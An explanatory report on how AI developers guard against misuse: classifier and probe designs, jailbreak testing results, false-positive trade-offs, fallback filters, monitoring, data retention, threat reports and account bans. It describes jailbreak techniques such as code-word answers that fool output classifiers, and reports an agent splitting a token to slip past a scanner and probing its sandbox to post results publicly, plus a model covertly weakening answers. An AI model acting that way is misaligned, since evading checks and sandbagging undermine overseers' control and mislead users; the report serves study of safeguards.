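The first version judged requests and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. For instance, they could have the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Such tricks also make the model perform worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two such tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They expect attackers to find tricks that reduce performance less.

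The researchers' first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool than the two separate classifiers but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they had a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Frequent false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because an alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

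The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, which uses the internal computations that the model performs anyway while it writes. For one medium-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They train the probe on its average score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

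In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But in the researchers' tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

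The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
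| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says that the final design adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original. The cost figure is plausible because the original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of an unprotected model, and the final design adds 3.5% of that amount, or a little under 1%.

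The comparison of refusals is weaker. The original figure of 0.38 percentage points was the difference in refusals between Claude with and without classifiers in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This amounts to about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The later figure of 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, on another model and with broader rules that also covered biological and nuclear weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so refusals fell by about a third from that baseline. The design without a probe refused even fewer, so adding the probe mainly saved money.

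The evidence that the final design is harder to break is also weak, because it rests on one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

### How long experts need

No developer claims that its filters are unbreakable, so the useful measure is how much time and skill it takes to defeat them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports what happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to defeat the launch version of the model's cybersecurity filters. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they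 could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

The institute was still testing when Fable 5 came out. It warns against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

Other testers took longer or failed. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch filters, and could then use the protected model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak but found none. A public competition on a similar set of filters drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked for one simple task. But the participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, so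 their results may be weaker evidence of how well the filters work than a few days of testing by specialists with better tools.

Anthropic expects its cybersecurity filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The filters therefore delay an attack and make it easier to detect, but the developer needs other measures to notice the attacker during that delay.

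### Fifty thousand wrong blocks

If harmful exchanges are rare, most of the exchanges that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose 100 of 100 million exchanges with a model are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others would block 95 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
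| Exchanges | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 99,950,000 |

Only about one block in 527 is correct. These numbers are invented, though the two rates resemble those in Anthropic's research. If 10,000 of the exchanges were harmful, the same filter would make 9,500 correct blocks and about 50,000 wrong ones, so roughly one block in six would be correct. The share of blocks that are correct therefore depends as much on how common the harm is as on how good the classifier is.

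Whether the trade is worth making depends on what each kind of block is worth. If *B* is the harm that an average correct block prevents and *C* is the cost of an average wrong one, the filter does more good than harm when:

95 × *B* > 50,000 × *C*

That means *B* has to be more than about 526 times *C*. If a wrong block wastes ten minutes of someone's time, a correct one has to prevent harm equivalent to at least 88 hours of a person's time. A filter against biological weapons can meet that standard even if only a small fraction of its correct blocks interrupt a real plan, but a filter against rude jokes can't. *B* is also smaller if the blocked person can easily get the same help elsewhere.

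The calculation treats exchanges as independent, but attackers try again. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Occasional successes are most useful to an attacker when a single answer is enough to do the damage, and much less useful when the attacker needs dozens of answers.

Wrong blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If 1% of the exchanges were about biology and all the wrong blocks fell there, biologists would lose 5% of their exchanges.

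Developers can make wrong blocks less disruptive by using fallback, where a less capable model answers the flagged request. The user still gets a reply, but of somewhat lower quality. Anthropic used this approach when it released Fable 5.

### Broad filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier filters covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said these were no longer enough because it was worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and because the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the underlying model was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use viruses of this kind to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

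Anthropic therefore redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Its filters for cybersecurity and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one) also redirected requests to that model.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, reports that this happened on about 5% of a typical user's queries. But Anthropic announced that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and a session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries, and one session in 20 had a single fallback, only 0.25% of queries would be affected. Anthropic's figure also includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. Nor is it comparable to the 0.05% from Anthropic's research, which was measured per query and came from much narrower filters.

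The effect also depended on where people used the model. In Anthropic's own applications, the weaker model answered automatically and the user saw a notice. In the programming interface that other companies use, developers got only a block with a stated reason unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

The same commentary defends the broad filters by arguing that the public was never offered Fable without them. The practical alternative was Opus for every request. This defense is convincing for programmers who rarely triggered the filters, but less so for biologists, who got Opus for most professional questions anyway.

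### The restriction users could not see

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with work that could let other companies build advanced language models, such as setting up training systems, because it worried about speeding up developers that might lack adequate safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model answered these requests itself, deliberately less well, instead of handing them to Opus, and did not tell the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

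Researchers objected within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research.

Weakening an answer without telling the user may be harder for an attacker to work around than an open block, but it makes false positives much worse. A user who sees a block can rephrase the question, complain or switch to another model, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may trust it or conclude that the model can't do the task. The developer also loses the complaints that would show where the filter goes wrong.

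Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the restriction visible. By 11 June, it had updated the system card to say that these requests, like the others, would fall back to an Opus model. Goldman quotes the company as warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the new filters.

### What the August update changed

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter with one it had trained on more detailed rules. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. It mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as students, doctors and patients who wanted help with laboratory results. Professional researchers gained much less, because their dual-use questions still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

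The update cut the number of fallbacks by 85%, so 100 fallbacks before it would have become about 15. The remaining fallbacks include requests that Anthropic still wants to block, so the 85% doesn't measure how much more accurate the filter became. The company says it checked that the new filter generally still catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for dangerous requests that now get through. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy and how much from a looser standard.

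Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers very likely harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and the August update narrowed the margin for biology. In September, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because that model had stronger hacking skills. Fable 5.1's filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

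Anthropic has also extended the filters to its other models as these have improved. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5 sends dual-use biology questions to Opus 5, which has no such fallback for biology. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user types nothing suspicious. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again.

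Some users pay for requests that filters block by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests about biology, distillation and the development of language models even if it blocks them before the model has written anything. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters, and that these categories have the fewest false positives. The charge makes sense as a deterrent because attackers need many attempts, but a scientist whose legitimate question is blocked also pays, unless her organisation qualifies for looser filters.

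### Scores for a model that does not always answer

Filters also make it harder for outsiders to find out what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble independent evaluators had with Fable 5. When the model declined a test question, they had to decide whether to count that as a failure, leave the question out or accept the answer from Opus 4.8.

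Counting refusals as failures, instead of scoring the fallback answers, made little difference to Fable 5's broad averages but a large difference to its science scores. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, gave it an overall score of 75.14% with fallback answers and 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity were refused.

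Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and published a blended score. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of its tasks. Claude Code, the Anthropic program used to run the model in that test, recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the log could credit Fable 5 with work that Opus had done. ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

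The results with filters show what the public can use, and the results without them show what the model could do if someone broke the filters. Only Anthropic and its chosen testers could measure the model without filters. The results with filters can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier, so a score from June 2026 is a poor guide to how Fable 5 answered health questions in August.

### Traffic that never reached the filters

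A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a large part of its own contractors' traffic had not passed through its blocking classifiers for biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises the company's report, these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

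The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no alarms. Outside companies had hired and vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a known weapon. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model, not just rate fixed answers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 were deliberate safety tests, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found a few dual-use conversations but no clear misuse.

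That is reassuring, though it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous conversations, and people read fewer than 100 of them. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger. It also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about, and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

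The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

Smaller errors elsewhere in the system can also let harmful text past a good classifier. In tests of the 2025 prototype, one participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Red-teamers who test only the classifier would miss such a fault, and none of the published detection rates include traffic that skips the filter entirely.

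### What a company that builds on the model can add

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain it or attach a probe to its internal computations. But it can write its own instructions for the model, add its own checks, and decide what happens after a block, for example by setting up a fallback.

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from Intel, tests how much such a wrapper helps. The wrapper searches each request for suspicious phrases and adds safety instructions when it finds them. It marks outside documents as material to read, not obey, a technique called spotlighting. It also replaces an answer with a refusal if the request looked risky and the answer contains instructions.

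Khan and colleagues tested one version of the wrapper on six models. The share of attacks that led to unsafe behaviour fell from 12.9% to 7.1% on one model and from 10.2% to 3.6% on another. These two models were the most vulnerable without the wrapper, and the other four showed no statistically significant change. Each test was run only once, and neither improvement would be significant under the stricter threshold normally used for six comparisons.

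Spotlighting was the most useful part, stopping every prompt injection in the test on all six models by itself. It is a sensible first step for a company whose product reads emails or web pages, though an attacker who knows about it may do better than the test's fixed examples.

The search for suspicious phrases was much less reliable. It recognised 38.7% of the attacks in their plain form and 0.4% after simple changes to the spelling or format. Cleaning up the text first raised this to 45.8%. Flagging an attack also made no clear difference to whether the model behaved safely.

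Some additions to the wrapper made things worse. To reduce over-refusal, an early version told the model not to refuse certain requests on general legal grounds. With that version, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex complied with 10.7% of harmful requests, up from 1.3% without the wrapper. The difference in overall unsafe behaviour was not statistically significant, but Khan and colleagues concluded that the model had treated the instruction as permission. The wrapper had been developed on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the same instructions did less harm. A company that switches models, even to a newer version from the same supplier, would therefore have to retest its filters with both harmful and harmless requests.

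## How do developers watch what their models are used for?

Developers keep records of how people use their models and search those records for signs of misuse. They do this to find out who sent a request and what the answer was for, because a filter can stop an exchange but can't establish either. Automated systems do most of the searching, and investigators look into the cases that seem serious.

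### From one blocked request to a network

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread and escape the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians. But they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the application.

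The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that stored no conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

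Much of an investigation is working out which accounts belong together. In one Chinese surveillance case, two linked operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Strangers can also share a VPN, so investigators say how sure they are. In a similar case, Anthropic had high confidence that the same actor controlled two groups of accounts, but only medium confidence that this actor was a government contractor.

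OpenAI's investigations can grow in the same way. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a supposed community of experts in Israel. The group's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

Developers publish some of what they learn. Anthropic lists web domains and network addresses so that other companies can search their own records for them, and it shares more sensitive details privately. For example, after finding a network of deceptive dating apps, it told Apple and Google who had published them and how they had got through app store review.

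### Harm spread over many requests

The dating apps also show why it isn't enough to check exchanges one at a time. A studio in China promised users real people on more than 20 apps but used Claude to play most of the profiles. In two weeks, over 4,700 artificial personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

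In another case, a buyer for Russian government and defence customers used Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane". The purpose was clear only from other documents, in which the buyer explained how to send goods through a third country to avoid European trade controls.

A simplified calculation shows how weak signals add up. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a smuggler, and each of the smuggler's requests is 1.2 times as likely to come from a smuggler as from an honest buyer. If the requests are independent, the odds that the user is a smuggler after *n* requests are:

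odds = (1 / 100,000) × 1.2<sup>n</sup>

The smuggler in this invented example sends 60 requests over four months, divided equally among six accounts.

| Records that the system compares | Requests | Probability that the user is a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| A single exchange | 1 | 0.001% |
| One account over four months | 10 | 0.006% |
| All six accounts over 30 days | 15 | 0.015% |
| All six accounts over four months | 60 | 36% |

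Requests from the same project tend to resemble each other, so 60 real ones would be weaker evidence than this. Even at 36%, nearly two in three suspects would be honest, which is a good reason to have a person check before the company bans anyone.

Stolen access keys create the opposite problem, because they mix honest and malicious requests in one account. A French-speaking hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A developer has to know each customer's normal use to notice this.

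### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

Staff can't read millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system omits groups with too few users, so that analysts learn about a type of use without learning about a particular person.

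Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, but together they showed a coordinated effort.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it can also hide a lone attacker whose requests resemble nobody else's. This kind of analysis is therefore better for discovering new types of misuse than for catching one person. To catch one person, a developer usually has to store conversations long enough to link them to specific accounts.

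### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which covers Fable and Mythos, took effect in June 2026. It affected organisations with zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored none of their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nothing changed for users of its consumer applications, because the company already stored their conversations.

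Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If the system deletes each exchange immediately, it can't recognise the series. Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read those that the automated systems flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

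Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Banks, law firms and drug companies work under strict rules about who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that if they let another company hold that data, they may have to notify clients and change contracts. Some firms understood the security argument but still couldn't use the models.

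It is also unclear why the data should be kept for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but doesn't defend that number. A patient attacker can spread requests over several months, but storing data for longer would expose more of it to theft.

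### Leaving the records with the customer

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible organisations keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Software periodically scans the records for patterns across conversations, such as attempted cyberattacks or signs of a stolen key.

If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the case identifies the type of harm and the conversations involved, and the team reviews those conversations and reports back to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't read the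 conversations behind it.

The customer's team may find the review difficult. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the encrypted safety records, so they presumably need another copy of the conversation to judge an alert. On Anthropic's own platform, the test version also doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts. The gap in agent sessions is notable because the system is meant partly to catch agents that exceed their instructions.

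Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and need people to handle the alerts. This may be a small addition for a large bank that already watches for misuse by its own employees, but a small company could find it harder to staff.

The arrangement should work best when an outsider is responsible for the misuse, for instance a thief using the customer's access key, and is much weaker when the customer is responsible. If the platform that served the virologists had used this system, it would have received the warnings about its own users. Anthropic would know about an alert and could question the customer, but it could not check the answer against the conversations. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible.

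OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers can keep the data themselves or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys they control. By November, OpenAI was also testing a way to hide conversations from itself even while its models process them, according to Metz.

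### Monitoring what agents do

An agent can also take many harmless-looking steps towards a harmful result even when no user is malicious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then in limited use inside the company, that could work by itself for very long periods. While trying to solve a problem, it found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and tried to retrieve them.

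A scanner detected an authentication token, a code that grants access to a system, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

In another case, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. But the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results to a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

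OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all those they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason. The attempt failed, but another company might have rated it as more serious.

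OpenAI gave no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The test suggests that monitoring whole sequences helps, but it does not show how often the monitoring fails. The monitoring also sometimes interrupts users unnecessarily. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce these interruptions.

Alerting the user makes sense when an agent exceeds its instructions. But a criminal who receives that alert will tell the agent to continue, so the developer needs a separate way to learn about deliberate misuse. Monitoring also helps only if it is switched on, as OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face.

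### What 832 banned accounts reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed published figures on misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares each user's actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. In 69% of accounts, the user had developed tools for an attack, usually malware. Only 6.5% had used Claude to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

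The researchers gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still scores above zero. The score is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

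Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques as the user with the maximum score, who ran a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. That campaign stood out because Claude carried out many stages of the attack by itself.

The share of users rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is making attackers more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

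Better detection alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose there are 1,000 higher-risk and 2,000 low-risk attackers in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 10% of both groups in the first half, a third of the banned users are higher-risk. If it then catches 25% of the higher-risk attackers and still 10% of the low-risk ones, the higher-risk share rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed. The researchers also observed more work inside victims' networks, which supports their explanation, but better detection could affect that figure too.

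The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques used, which may have excluded people Anthropic stopped early.

### Why threat reports are hard to compare

Anthropic has also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not publish how many institutions or accounts it searched. The search shows one drawback of monitoring, since many of the scientists whose work it covered had apparently come under suspicion because of where they worked.

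OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network can contain a few accounts or many, so this number can't be compared with Anthropic's 832 accounts.

OpenAI's case studies often reveal more about the people behind an operation than about how much the model helped. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later asked it to improve progress reports on the same campaign. OpenAI learned of operations that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

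A Russian group that OpenAI banned in October 2026 also used the company's models mainly to write reports to a superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see the group using its models to create material for the campaign. Such reports can reveal a lot, but their writers have reason to exaggerate their success.

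Each developer also sees only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use several models at different stages. Google has an advantage because its threat intelligence team also investigates attacks on other companies, so it can start an investigation from the malware as well as from the account. In November 2025, Google described an experimental program that prompted its Gemini model to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection.

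All three companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. The reports are good evidence that a type of misuse occurs, and they help defenders recognise it. They can't show how common it is, because the companies seldom publish how many accounts they checked, flagged and investigated. Outsiders also can't judge how often monitoring harms honest users without knowing how many suspicions were wrong.

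### Outside reports and legal duties

Developers learn of some problems only because someone outside the company reports them, as with the contractors who misused a key to Anthropic's models. Developers accept reports from users, victims and security researchers, and some pay researchers for finding flaws.

California's SB 53 also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers usually have 15 days to report one, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

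The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk. Dating scams, propaganda and most of the surveillance in the companies' threat reports would not qualify, so the public learns about them only if a company chooses to disclose them.

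The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For companies that sign the EU's code of practice, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
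| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If customers hold the conversations and review the alerts themselves, the developer may have to rely on them to learn of reportable incidents.

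## What can be done when a released model causes trouble?

When the developer of a closed model learns of a problem, it can act against one account, change the service for every user, or withdraw the model. The wider responses work better if the fault lies in the model, but they also affect people who did nothing wrong. The table lists the responses roughly from narrowest to widest, with approximate speeds counted from the decision to act.

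| Response | Speed | Can the developer undo it? | What it stops | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or ban | Minutes | Yes, on appeal | Misuse from one account | Users banned by mistake |
| Referral to the police | Hours or days | No | Possibly an attack, if the police act | Harmless people who come under suspicion |
| New standing instructions | Hours | Yes | Some unwanted behaviour | Users whose ordinary answers change |
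| New filter | Days or weeks | Yes | One kind of request | People with similar harmless requests |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Yes, if the old version still exists | Unwanted behaviour the model has learned | Developer; users who preferred the old behaviour |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Yes | Faults that came with an update | Users who benefited from the update |
| Suspension | Hours | Yes | All use of the model | All its users |
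| Retirement | Usually on a planned date | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights | All use of the model | Users attached to it; businesses that built on it |

### Mistaken bans

Developers ban accounts for reasons that differ widely in seriousness. Anthropic's reasons include repeated violations of its usage policy, but also opening an account from a place it doesn't serve. OpenAI considers how severe a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. It says it "may" notify users of its reasons, so some people may never learn why they lost access.

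The best public figures on mistaken bans come from appeals. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 10.6% of the number appealed.

Appeals used to succeed less often. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals (4.2%), according to its *Platform Security* (2025). In the second half of 2025, it reversed 1,700 after 52,000 appeals (3.3%), according to a campaign site's copy of its figures, No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*. The jump in the success rate in 2026 suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, though its reviewers may also have become more lenient.

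Anthropic reversed fewer than 4 in every 1,000 bans, but the error rate could be higher because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and some of the others may have had a good case. Applying the 10.6% success rate of appeals to all 11.4 million bans would give 1.2 million mistakes. That would likely overstate the total, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

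A mistaken ban can leave someone without a tool they need for work while they wait for a decision. Anthropic limits the damage a little by letting banned users of its consumer plans log in to export their data.

### When to tell the police

Banning a user's account doesn't warn anyone who might be in danger. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

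OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the shooter's account, and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police but decided against it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (CP24, 2026). Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the conversations had included a mass shooting at a shopping mall. It also cites an earlier report that some of OpenAI's safety staff had urged the company to alert the authorities.

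The attacker soon opened a second account and kept discussing violence there until the attack. OpenAI found that account only after the police had named her. The ban did not keep her away from the model or help the company keep track of her.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a statement quoted by Seek Your Sounds. Requiring the risk to be imminent is a problem because people can plan an attack for months. A warning in June 2025 would have given the police far more time than one in February 2026, but this requirement made an early warning less likely.

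The company told the minister that it would refer the same account under its new procedure. But its letter still used the phrase "an imminent and credible risk", so outsiders can't tell where the new threshold lies. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national minimum.

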